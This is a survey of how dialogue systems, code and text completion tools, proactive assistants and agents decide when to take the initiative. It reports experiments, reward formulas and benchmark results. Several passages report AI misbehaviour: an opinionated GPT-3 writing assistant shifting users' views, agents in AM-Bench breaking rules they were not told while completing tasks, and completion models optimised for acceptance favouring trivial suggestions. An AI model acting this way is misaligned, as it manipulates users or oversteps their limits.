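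An earlier study of ELVIS, *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent* by Walker, Hindle and colleagues, tested whether that saving was worth the extra errors. Six people used a system-led version and six used a mixed-initiative one, each making three calls to find details such as the time of a meeting. The average recognition score, a measure of how much of the caller's meaning the system understood, was 0.90 for the system-led version and 0.72 for the mixed-initiative one. Callers to the mixed-initiative version still needed fewer turns, about 15 against 22. But they fell silent more often, and the system had to give a hint about four times per call, compared with about once in the system-led version.

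Nearly everyone completed the tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in total time or overall satisfaction. Walker and colleagues then estimated which measures predicted satisfaction. Recognition mattered about twice as much as the number of turns, and the system-led version scored higher on the resulting combined measure.

Walker and colleagues expected the mixed version to improve as people got used to it, and it did. Its recognition score was 0.69 on the first call and 0.80 on the third, and its callers went from saying they "rarely" knew what they could say to saying they "often" did. The researchers thought it would overtake the system-led version with more practice, but three calls were too few to show this. The third task may also have been easier than the second, because the system-led version's recognition score rose between them too, from 0.82 to 0.94.

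In the later ELVIS experiment, the system learned which style to use. In 219 calls by 73 people, it picked a style at random early in each call and kept to it. Walker scored each call with a formula fitted to users' satisfaction, and the program worked out which choices led to the highest scores. It settled on the system-led style. Callers had rated the system-led calls 28.9 out of 40 on average and the mixed-initiative ones 25.0. Six new people then used the version with the learned choices and rated it 31.7, although their calls took longer than the average training call.

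Walker's formula gave speech recognition twice as much weight as whether callers thought they had completed the task, which favored any design that restricted what people said. The mixed-initiative version also gave callers less information about what they could ask for, so it is hard to separate the effect of letting them lead from the effect of giving them less help.

### Changing the lead during a call

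ELVIS kept the same style for a whole call to avoid confusing people. Diane Litman and Shimei Pan's TOOT, which read out train timetables, could change style during a call. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* describes three settings for initiative (system, mixed or user) and three for confirmation (explicit, implicit or none). In the adaptable version, a caller could say "change strategy" at any point. Like any adaptable system, it relied on the user to recognize that the style of conversation was the problem, and here that user was a struggling caller. Litman and Pan later built an adaptive TOOT, which automatically became more directive when it detected speech recognition problems.

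MIMIC, a telephone service for cinema showtimes, also adjusted itself, but drew on more than recognition errors. In *MIMIC*, Chu-Carroll describes how the system accumulates evidence from what the caller says during the call and adapts its style of reply to match. She and Brown had tried tracking such cues on transcripts, and MIMIC did it in a working service. She also kept the tracking of initiative separate from the choice of what to say, so that a designer could change when the system takes the lead without rewriting the rest.

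### Learning when to lead: NJFun

Designers still had to decide when a change of style was worthwhile. Singh and colleagues left that decision to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which lead to good outcomes. Their system, NJFun, needed an activity, a place and a time of day from each caller. It repeatedly had to choose how open-ended to make its questions and whether to confirm what it had heard.

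The method has three ingredients. A state is a short description of the call so far. NJFun's states recorded seven facts:

- whether it had greeted the caller
- which item it was working on
- how confident the recogniser was, or how the caller had answered a confirmation question
- whether it had a value for the item
- how many times it had asked
- which kind of grammar it had last used
- whether there had been trouble earlier in the call

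This made 62 possible states. Singh and colleagues left out much that might have been useful, because with more states they would have had too few calls to learn from.

An action is something the system may do in a given state. In 42 of its states, NJFun had two actions to choose from. In some, it could ask a question in a more open or a more restrictive way. In others, where it already had an answer, it could confirm the answer or move on. These choices allow 2⁴², or more than four trillion, complete policies, far too many to test one by one.

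The reward, given only at the end of the call, was 1 if the system ended up searching for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's instructions, and −1 otherwise.

To collect data, the researchers had 54 AT&T employees make 311 calls in which NJFun chose at random between its options. From the records they counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. The value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s* is then

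*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *R* is the immediate reward and *P* is the estimated probability of moving to state *s*′. The sum is over the possible next states, and the maximum is the value of the best action *a*′ in each. For example, if an open greeting leads to a state worth 0.5 in 70 per cent of calls and to one worth −0.4 in the rest, its value is 0.35 − 0.12, or 0.23, and the system should use it if the restrictive greeting is worth less. The program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing, so that the reward at the end of a call affects the values of the earlier choices that led to it. Horvitz had assigned values to outcomes by hand, whereas NJFun needed only a definition of success.

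The learned policy started with an open question. If that failed, NJFun asked a narrower one, usually requesting only the activity but often letting users add other details when they gave the place. It mostly confirmed answers when the recogniser's confidence was low, though the cut-off varied by item.

Twenty-one new people then made 124 calls to the trained system. They completed the task in 64 per cent of calls, against 52 per cent in the random phase, a gain that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). A more lenient measure, which gave credit for partly correct searches, improved significantly. Callers' ratings did not change significantly.

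Experience made a large difference. Completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent on people's third to sixth tasks, but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on their first two, although that drop could be chance. Each training caller had up to six tasks, so most of the calls NJFun learned from came from people who had some practice. Singh and colleagues suggest retraining the system if most of its callers are new.

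They also compared the learned policy with simpler ones by picking out the training calls that happened to follow each one. The twelve calls that matched the learned policy averaged 0.67 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the eleven that matched a policy of always letting the user lead and always confirming averaged 0.27. But those twelve calls had also been used to select the learned policy, and with new callers it averaged 0.27 too. The experiment is better evidence that the method beats random choice than that it beats a policy chosen by a sensible designer.

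ELVIS learned to lead from the start, while NJFun learned to let the caller begin. The two results are compatible because NJFun could switch to narrower questions after a misunderstanding, whereas ELVIS kept the same style throughout a call. NJFun also needed only three details, which a caller could give in one sentence, and its reward did not depend on how well it had understood the caller along the way, as long as the final search was right.

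### After the fixed grammar

Language models removed much of the original reason for having the system lead the conversation. A model can turn a caller's request for "somewhere warm in March, not too far" into a destination, a date and a limit on flying time, without anyone having listed those phrases beforehand. It can also ask for missing details, as agents now do with clarifying questions on longer tasks. An open greeting, which was risky for NJFun, is now the normal way to begin.

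The main risk now is misinterpreting what the user means, more than misrecognizing her words, and a fluent model gives fewer signs of trouble. ELVIS usually reported when it failed to understand, but a model that has misread "not too far" may respond with a plausible list of flights. Confirming when confidence is low still makes sense if the confidence estimate reflects the meaning as well as the words.

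Researchers still study initiative in terms similar to those Walker and Whittaker used. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021) defines initiative as control over the direction of the dialogue and credits them with the first systematic study of it.

The effect of experience probably carries over too. Callers to the mixed version of ELVIS began without knowing what they could say, and newcomers facing an empty text box have much the same problem. Someone who has used an assistant for months knows which requests it handles well and can lead from the first sentence, but a first-time user may do better with a few specific questions. NJFun's results suggest that a balance tuned on regular users can be wrong for beginners.

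## Inline completion of code and text

Inline completion proposes text or code at the cursor whenever the user pauses, or even at every keystroke. The user presses a key to accept the proposal or keeps typing. This mostly avoids the problem of who leads each exchange, which telephone systems had to settle. The program has a great deal of initiative but very little autonomy, because nothing enters the document until the user accepts it.

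### From a keystroke to a suggestion

Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in Gmail, brought inline completion to a very large number of people. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, describe what happens as someone types:

1. Gmail checks that the message is eligible and sends a request to a server with each new keystroke.
2. The model takes in the text so far, the subject line, any email the user is answering, the date and time, and the user's locale, which tells it whether to write "behavior" or "behaviour".
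3. It extends the text one word at a time and keeps several of the most probable versions, until each one reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length.
4. The system scores each version by its probability, adjusted for length. If the best one falls below a threshold, the user sees nothing.
5. Otherwise Gmail displays the best version after the cursor.

Suggestions have to appear quickly, since they are useless once the user has typed past them. Google required nine out of ten requests to finish within 60 milliseconds. That ruled out Transformers, the design behind today's language models, which predicted emails better than older recurrent networks but took about twice as long at a similar size.

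Longer suggestions save more typing but are much less reliable. When Chen and colleagues tested a recurrent network on emails people had already written, its one-word suggestions matched the real text 85 per cent of the time and its five-word suggestions 32 per cent.

The team chose the threshold in step 4 to produce a target number of suggestions. The score measures how predictable the next words are, not whether the user wants help with them. Google reported that the system saved users over a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users at the time, so this was less than one character per user per week, although many users wrote little or used languages that Smart Compose did not cover.

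GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, works in much the same way. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of August 2022. When the programmer paused, Copilot sent part of her code to a language model and displayed the result as grey "ghost text". She could also request code by describing it in a comment and then waiting, so either side could take the initiative without a chat window.

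### Accept, edit, dismiss or ignore

The user usually accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab and dismisses it by pressing Escape or typing something else. The 2022 Copilot let her look through up to three alternatives first. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, she can also accept a suggestion one word at a time, snooze suggestions for a few minutes, or turn them off.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by two Microsoft teams, counts a suggestion as ignored, rather than dismissed, if the user neither accepts nor explicitly dismisses it. In the newest version it describes, users dismissed only 1.7 per cent of ghost-text suggestions and 5.3 per cent of those displayed more conspicuously, such as in a side-by-side rewrite. A low dismissal rate is therefore weak evidence of how many suggestions people wanted.

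Using Tab to accept suggestions also causes problems, because the same key indents code. The Microsoft teams surveyed about 200 of the most active users in an internal trial in the summer of 2026 and received 25 replies. Sixteen people described problems or improvements they wanted, and six of them complained about suggestions that intercepted Tab or Enter, appeared while they were typing or were hard to dismiss. Because the question prompted complaints, the replies cannot show how common these problems are.

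### The time spent checking

People who ignore a suggestion have usually noticed it, and often read some of it. Mozannar and colleagues tried to measure how much time this takes. They asked 21 people at Microsoft, 11 of whom had never used Copilot, to spend up to 20 minutes on a programming task, such as writing tests or analysing a dataset. Straight afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their session, split wherever Copilot displayed a suggestion or the participant responded to one. They labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one.

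Checking suggestions took the most time, at 22.4 per cent of the average session, compared with 14 per cent for writing new code. Five activities that existed only because of Copilot together took 51.5 per cent: checking suggestions, editing them, waiting for them, writing comments to prompt them, and accepting them to check later.

Many suggestions came at a bad moment. Programmers accepted 34 per cent of all suggestions but only 7 per cent of those shown while they were writing new code. They accepted 11 per cent of those shown while they were writing a prompt, when they presumably wanted to finish the request in their own words. After a period of writing new code, they were most likely to check a suggestion next.

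These figures do not show that Copilot slowed anyone down, because the study had no comparison group working without it and some of the checking replaced time that people would have spent typing or searching the web. Seventeen of the 21 participants said they finished faster with Copilot. Copilot's models have changed a great deal since August 2022, so the percentages may no longer hold, although a more accurate model reduces checking only if people know when they can trust it.

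### From the cursor to the next edit

A completion can only add text where the user is already working, but much of programming is changing existing code. If a programmer renames a variable in one line, she has to change every other line that uses it. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo et al., 2025) proposes that a model use her recent edits to predict where she will make the next change and what it will be. The paper contrasts this with chat-based editing, which can make complex changes but requires her to stop and describe them.

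Copilot's 2026 model both completes text at the cursor and suggests edits elsewhere. It receives the current file, snippets of code the programmer viewed recently, a record of her recent edits, and the line that contains the cursor. It returns a list of changes, each for a specific line and file, or no changes. In one example, a programmer is renaming a parameter from "fish" to "food". The model completes the word at the cursor and corrects two later lines and one in another file. After she accepts the first change, the editor can immediately show the next, which it has already stored, so she can go through the list by pressing Tab.

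The earlier version of Copilot used three separate models and always tried completion first. In a program about feeding penguins, it extended the letters "Fa" in a class name to "FastingPenguin". The new model treated the letters as a typo and changed them to "Fish".

Next-edit prediction gives the program more of the initiative because it also proposes where the user should go next. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026), a study of security problems in these tools, warns that developers may be less likely to inspect changes that span several lines or files.

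### Learning to show nothing

Mozannar and colleagues suggested that Copilot could hide suggestions while the programmer was writing a prompt and offer several once she had finished. This would require knowing what she was doing. They built small models to predict her activity from Copilot's records, but had too little data for good predictions.

A simpler method is to predict whether the user will accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) cites an independent analysis by Parth Thakkar of how Copilot did this in 2022. A small statistical model calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language, the characters just before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. The Cursor engineers' best guess is that the score estimated the probability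 of acceptance.

For Cursor, a code editor whose completion feature is called Tab, they wanted a model that would avoid producing poor suggestions in the first place, so they trained it with reinforcement learning on users' responses. In their simplified version, the model receives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability that she will accept is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

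0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is greater than zero, the reward for silence, only when *p* is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The designers can set any other threshold *t* by using rewards of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one, since the expected reward is then *p* − *t*.

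This is Horvitz's threshold for acting, with a benefit of 0.75 and a harm of 0.25. It implies that an unwanted suggestion does a third as much harm as a wanted one does good. If Copilot's 15 per cent was a probability of acceptance, it implied a ratio of harm to benefit of less than a fifth. Cursor gives 25 per cent as an example, and its real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

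A threshold of 25 per cent is the minimum chance of acceptance for a single suggestion. The average acceptance rate should be higher, because many of the suggestions shown will be much more likely to be accepted.

The training uses a method called policy gradient. The model varies its responses, and each update makes rewarded responses more likely and penalised ones less likely. In symbols, the average reward *J* changes with the model's parameters θ according to

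∇*J*(θ) = E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) ]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's response, *R* is the reward, and π is the probability that the model gives that response. E is the average over many cases. The reward for silence is zero, so it never directly makes silence more likely. Silence becomes more likely when penalties make the alternatives less likely.

The formula holds only for data from the current version of the model, since an older version would have shown different suggestions. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before the next step, which took one and a half to two hours in September 2025. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day at the time, so Cursor had plenty of responses to learn from.

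The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they did a similar amount of work. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, the new model would show them 79, of which they would accept about 30 and pass over 49 instead of 70. Almost all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would not have accepted.

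The Microsoft teams got a similar result for Copilot without retraining the model. If a user ignored ghost text and moved the cursor, the same suggestion could reappear in a different form. In a randomised test, users with a fix for this dismissed 22.4 per cent fewer suggestions, and the number they accepted did not change significantly. The editor also waits 200 milliseconds before showing a stored suggestion, because one that appears too quickly can interrupt typing. The teams kept this delay because removing it did not significantly improve how people responded to suggestions.

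### What the acceptance rate misses

The acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepts, is easy to record. Mozannar and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 Copilot users in which people who accepted more suggestions also tended to feel more productive. This does not show that they worked faster, and the two experiments the paper cites on speed had mixed results. In one, 95 programmers wrote a web server, and those with Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time. In the other, 24 people preferred Copilot but did not finish significantly sooner. Both experiments used early versions of Copilot.

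Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before judging it. Some participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study did so because highlighted code is easier to read than grey text. Others accepted several lines in a row to see where they led, because Copilot often offered one line at a time. Participants accepted 98 per cent of the suggestions they intended to check later and edited 53 per cent of those they accepted, compared with 18 per cent of the accepted suggestions they had checked first. Including the time spent checking after acceptance raised the average checking time for the postponed cases from about 3 seconds to 15. The researchers recommend measuring how much accepted code remains after, for example, ten minutes.

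An acceptance rate also depends on which suggestions the program shows. If a designer raises the threshold for display, the rate goes up even though the model is no better at writing code. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *NES* that more than 20,000 developers at the Chinese company Ant Group accepted 43 per cent of next-edit suggestions. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 34 per cent in Mozannar and colleagues' study, because the two tools offered different kinds of suggestions at different moments.

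A model trained to maximise acceptance may learn to make small, safe suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters users have kept 30 seconds and five minutes after acceptance.

One of the two measures can rise while the other falls. The Microsoft teams tested their 2026 model against the two models it was meant to replace, before adapting the editor to it. The number of accepted suggestions per user rose by about 3 per cent, which could be chance, but the number of characters kept after 30 seconds fell by 13 per cent. If the teams had measured only acceptance, the replacement would have looked harmless. After they adapted the editor, the fall in characters kept was about 3 per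 cent and no longer statistically significant.

Counting characters favors longer suggestions, which can raise the total even if users delete the same proportion. The team had already trained the model to avoid half-finished suggestions, such as a function heading with no body, and the average length rose from 38 to 59 characters per change. A five-minute window also misses bugs found the following week.

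Deletion is not always final. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) uses 53,600 developer edits to test whether language models can predict what will happen to a piece of generated code. The models can answer that the developer will delete it, but they are told that a snippet deleted at an intermediate stage may be back in the final version. A tool that checks for the snippet only once, at a fixed time, would record some of these cases as failures.

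### Suggestions in emails and essays

A suggestion can also change what people write. Chen and colleagues tested Smart Compose on emails that people had already written, which shows how well it predicts their words but not how it might alter them. Such an effect is likely because the system is designed to favour probable text, and the team checked that it had memorised only phrases that many users share. Its suggestions therefore lean towards what most people would say. To counter this, Google added a small model of each user's sent mail. When someone who worked on the product typed "Will this work for sm", the general model offered "small group", while the combined one offered "smartcompose". People accepted about 6 per cent more suggestions as a result.

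Some suggestions contained assumptions that the writer had not expressed. The model proposed asking about "him" after a sentence about meeting an investor, and about "her" after one about a nurse. Google responded by removing every suggestion with a gendered pronoun. This was blunt but sensible, because people accept suggestions with a single key, often without a second look.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested whether a writing assistant can influence its users' opinions. In an online experiment, 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant, based on GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The writers then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant's side influenced both the posts and the survey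 answers.

The assistant in this experiment took much more initiative than Smart Compose. Whenever a writer stopped for three quarters of a second, it began a suggestion of at least two sentences, revealed letter by letter. Writers could accept it one word at a time or ask for another. A tool that only finishes common phrases has less room to argue for anything. The experiment covered only one topic, and it measured opinions soon after the writing, so it does not show how long the effect lasts. The writers had full control over every word, but the assistant still influenced them. Accepting text word by word with Tab lets people reject what they disagree with, but it protects them less against an argument that seems reasonable as they read it.

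### Completion beside agents

Programmers in 2026 can also ask an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools, to write a whole change. An agent usually waits for a request and then does much more work than a completion tool, which offers small suggestions without being asked.

Completion remains in heavy use. The Microsoft teams report that it accounts for more than 70 per cent of the occasions on which Copilot's inline system could offer an edit, and next edits account for the rest. When they replaced the separate completion model with their next-edit model, without additional training, users accepted 22 per cent fewer suggestions and kept 19 per cent fewer characters. Cursor reached 400 million daily requests in 2025, but Tab makes a request whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, so this figure mostly counts typing. None of these numbers gives the share of new code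 that comes from completion rather than from agents.

The Microsoft survey went to some of the most active users of inline suggestions. Of the 19 people who said how often they used them, 12 did so at least three days a week and seven did so less often. The group is too small to conclude much about programmers in general, but the results suggest that even people who like inline suggestions do not rely on them every day.

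## Assistants that offer help and agents that ask questions

Inline completion rarely has to start a conversation. A chat assistant or an agent can also take the initiative by offering help that nobody requested or by stopping to ask a question before going on. Both take some of the user's attention but are supposed to save more than they take.

### From watching to offering

A proactive assistant offers help or starts work without a request. It has to watch what the user is doing, infer what she might need, and choose a moment and a form for the offer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, describe an assistant for programmers, built on the language model GPT-4o, that works like this:

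1. It reads the current code and earlier chat messages, and the error output if the program has just failed.
2. It drafts a few suggestions of different kinds, such as fixing a bug, writing tests or finishing incomplete code. The researchers chose the kinds by sorting 100 questions that programmers had put to ChatGPT.
3. It waits until the programmer has been idle for five seconds, and leaves at least 20 seconds after the last suggestion or chat. If she starts coding before the suggestions arrive, it drops them. If her program fails, it offers a fix at once.
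4. It lists each suggestion in the chat panel as a single sentence. She can open it, preview the change in her own code, ask about it or delete it. She can also press a button to request suggestions.

Step 3 contains two decisions that *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) separates: which events should make the system check whether help is relevant, and which conditions should make it offer help. A five-second pause may justify checking but not interrupting. The Office Assistant's rule about "Dear" used the same event for both decisions.

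### Experiments on proactive programming help

Chen and colleagues had 65 students work for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. One version worked as described above, one lacked the preview, and one was more persistent. The version without the preview raised the share of tests that the students' code passed by 18 per cent, and the other two raised it by about 12 per cent each.

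Part of this gain may have come from access to the code rather than from initiative. The proactive versions read the code directly, while people using the ordinary chat had to describe or paste it. A fairer comparison would have used a chat assistant that could read the code but waited for questions.

The persistent version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, showed five at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the model's instructions. Only 47 per cent of its users preferred it to ordinary chat, compared with 90 per cent for the otherwise similar version and 80 per cent for the one with the preview. Its users still passed more tests than they did with ordinary chat, so a company that measured only output would not have noticed how much the interruptions annoyed them.

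Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found a less clear benefit. They asked 18 computer science students to write three small programs, each with a different version of an assistant built on GPT-4. The first version only responded to prompts and code comments. The second also sent messages and edited code unprompted. The third added a visible cursor for the assistant, a short status message and discussions attached to particular lines of code. If the user began a message, the assistant cancelled whatever it was about to do.

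The students took about 17 minutes per task on average, with no significant difference between versions. They needed 34.5 seconds to make sense of each response from the first version and about 19 seconds with the proactive versions. But they rated the proactive versions as more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 1.6 for the first version, 4.6 for the second and 3.8 for the third. The third version's visible cursor and attached discussions may have made it less disruptive than the second, but that difference could be due to chance.

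### Which moments worked

Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They added proactive suggestions about code quality to an editor made by JetBrains, where two of them work, and 15 professional developers used it on their own projects for five days. The table compares their results with those of Pu and colleagues.

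| Moment of the offer | Study | Response |
|---|---|---|
| After pasting several lines of code | Pu and colleagues | 73% engaged |
| After writing a comment | Pu and colleagues | 69% engaged |
| After running the program | Pu and colleagues | 67% engaged |
| After finishing a block of code | Pu and colleagues | About half ignored |
| After committing (saving a finished set of changes) | Kuo and colleagues | 52% engaged |
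| After an unclear request to the assistant | Kuo and colleagues | 46% engaged, 23% dismissed |
| After rejecting an edit by the assistant | Kuo and colleagues | 31% engaged, 62% dismissed |

The percentages are not comparable between the two studies, because students counted as engaging when they replied to the assistant or used its code, while professionals only had to open the suggestion.

Offers of help generally worked best when people had finished something and were ready to look at it. Students experienced 18 disruptions while implementing a planned feature and only 4 while debugging, although debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions. Finishing a block of code was a poor cue for offering help because it happened so often, and the assistant frequently had nothing to add beyond praise. Comments were a mixed cue because some students wrote them as instructions, but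 one thought of them as "helpful little notes for myself".

The two student studies point to different answers about whether idle time is a good time to offer help. Chen and colleagues treated five seconds without activity as a chance to offer it. Pu and colleagues waited 30 seconds, and still found that students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard and wanted to try the problem before getting help. Chen and colleagues did not report results for each kind of trigger, so their overall gain doesn't show that a pause is a good time to offer help.

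The professionals' preference for offers after a commit may also not be due to timing alone. Those offers proposed a review of finished work and appeared in a corner of the screen instead of beside the cursor. Only 27 per cent of the developers rated the chat suggestions as reliable, which limits how much good timing could achieve.

Developers also took 45 seconds on average to respond to code from a proactive suggestion, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the chat themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that timely help is easier to absorb. The difference may also arise because people ask about harder problems than the assistant raises.

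No single setting suited everyone. Some developers wanted a review after every commit, while others preferred a keyboard shortcut. Several students in Chen and colleagues' experiment asked for an off switch or a way to change the frequency, controls the researchers had deliberately left out.

### Work that starts overnight

ChatGPT Pulse avoids having to choose a moment in the working day because, according to OpenAI, it researches topics overnight, based on past chats, and delivers the results in the morning. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported its launch that September to some paying customers, who would receive five to ten cards of news, research and other updates a day. An earlier feature, Tasks, let users schedule activities themselves, whereas Pulse also chooses the subject for them. VentureBeat describes Pulse as an apparent continuation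 of Tasks.

Users can switch Pulse off at any time and tell ChatGPT what they want to see. Pulse works only if they let ChatGPT remember past conversations. Connecting Gmail and Google Calendar is optional, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Can Now Deliver Custom Daily Updates*. Controls over what the system knows and whether it runs are easier for most people to understand than a probability threshold.

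OpenAI warns that Pulse may offer tips for a project the user has already completed, but the user can skip these in a second. The company also presents Pulse as a first step towards systems that take "helpful actions" without being asked. A wrong action taken overnight may affect other people for hours before the user sees it.

### Deciding whether to ask

A clarifying question interrupts work that the user has already requested. Its purpose is to find out what the user wants, unlike an approval prompt, which seeks permission for one particular action. To ask well, an agent has to notice that something is missing, judge whether it matters, and consider whether it could find the answer itself.

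Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a benchmark for long tasks, give a simple formula for the last two judgements. (This is George Pu of Scale AI, not Kevin Pu of the programming study.) They use it to choose which details to remove from a task, but an agent could use the same reasoning:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

A language model scores criticality and guessability as 0, 0.5 or 1. If a request to send a report leaves out the recipient, the criticality might be 1 and the guessability 0, which gives the highest priority, 1. A missing date format might score 0.5 on both, for a priority of 0.25. A detail that the agent can certainly guess has a priority of 0, however critical it is.

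The simplest way to make a model ask clarifying questions is to instruct it to. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found this insufficient, because the prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Another approach is to ask after a failure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a component called the Clarifier asks a specific question when a tool call fails for lack of information. For example, if a booking tool rejects a request because the date is missing, the Clarifier can ask for the date. But a tool can detect only that a required detail is missing, so if the agent fills in the wrong date, the booking still goes through. The agent in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* instead reports its uncertainty with every action,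 so it can also ask when a doubt arises halfway through a task.

Li and colleagues train the model with two rewards. The first teaches it how to ask. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or about 1.39. If the question is vague and the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, the reward is zero. The second reward teaches the model when to ask. It comes at the end, can be positive or negative, and depends on whether the query was ambiguous. This training needs queries with known answers and ambiguity labels, which everyday requests lack.

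### How benchmarks score questions

Early benchmarks used short exchanges in which asking a question was almost no burden. AmbigQA and ClariQ contain requests with several valid meanings, and QuestBench contains reasoning problems that are each missing exactly one fact. LHAW applies the idea to office work, code repair and tasks that combine several tools. It removes details about the goal, constraints, inputs or context from tasks that agents could at least partly complete, to produce 285 incomplete versions.

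They then ran agents on each version without letting them ask questions. If every attempt failed, the missing detail was critical. If some attempts succeeded and others failed, the detail mattered some of the time. If every attempt succeeded, the agents could infer the detail. This is a better test than asking a person whether a request sounds vague, because some vague requests cause no trouble.

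Next, the researchers gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, a language model that had access to the missing details. They divided the rise in each agent's success rate by the number of questions it asked. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Sonnet 0.17, so GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions for the same improvement.

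Asking more sometimes helped. On the code-repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Sonnet asked in 11 per cent and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These rates depend heavily on how the experimenters set the agent up. On office tasks from the same source, LHAW found that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87 per cent of attempts and Sonnet in 79 per cent. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested the same two models on a selection of these tasks and recorded 52 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 23 per cent for Sonnet. GPT-5.2 asked more often in both studies, but a claim that a model "asks too little" needs to specify the conditions.

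Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested this directly with newer models. They combined five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked questions in 26.6 per cent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with each of the other three. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, mostly because of that one harness.

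### The questions agents fail to ask

AM-Bench scores whether an agent finished the task separately from whether it obeyed the intended rules, such as a ban on opening certain files. When the request left out the rules, agents finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but no run both finished the task and followed the rules. With full instructions, 76.5 per cent of runs did both.

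The score of zero is harsh, since the agents broke rules that the request had not mentioned. It reflects the danger to the user more than the agents' judgement. But even if someone had answered every question the agents asked, Huang and colleagues estimate that success would have reached only 3.2 per cent. When the goal was missing, they estimate that answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. Both estimates are optimistic, because they assume that each answer would have restored all the missing information.

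Agents are better at noticing missing information when it stops them than when they can carry on without it. Pu, Lee and colleagues saw something similar. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than deleting the detail, because the agent confidently picked a file. Before starting an agent, users should state what it must not do, because it is unlikely to ask.

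### When a question is worth the trouble

People delegate work so that they can stop thinking about it, and answering an agent's questions returns part of that work to them. According to the LHAW paper, questions make the user switch her attention, may stop the work until she replies, and, when frequent, reduce her confidence in the agent. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, adds that excess questions can bring irrelevant information into the agent's context, which cancels out the benefit of asking more.

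One sentence in an agent's instructions can change how many questions it asks. In LHAW, when Sonnet was told that its user was sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When it was told that its user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124.

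The reply to the objection is that a wrong guess early in a long task can spoil the work that depends on it. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal rather than calendar quarters.

Suppose the job has two steps, building a table and then writing a report from it. The agent has an 80 per cent chance of guessing the right kind of quarter, and a question takes two minutes of the user's time. If it guesses wrong and she finds out at the end, she loses 40 minutes reading the report, explaining the mistake and waiting for a new one. The following figures are invented, but they show how the choice works:

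| What the agent does | Expected loss to the user |
|---|---|
| Asks before building the table | 2 minutes |
| Asks after building the table, when a wrong guess delays her by 15 minutes | 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5 minutes |
| Never asks | 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes |

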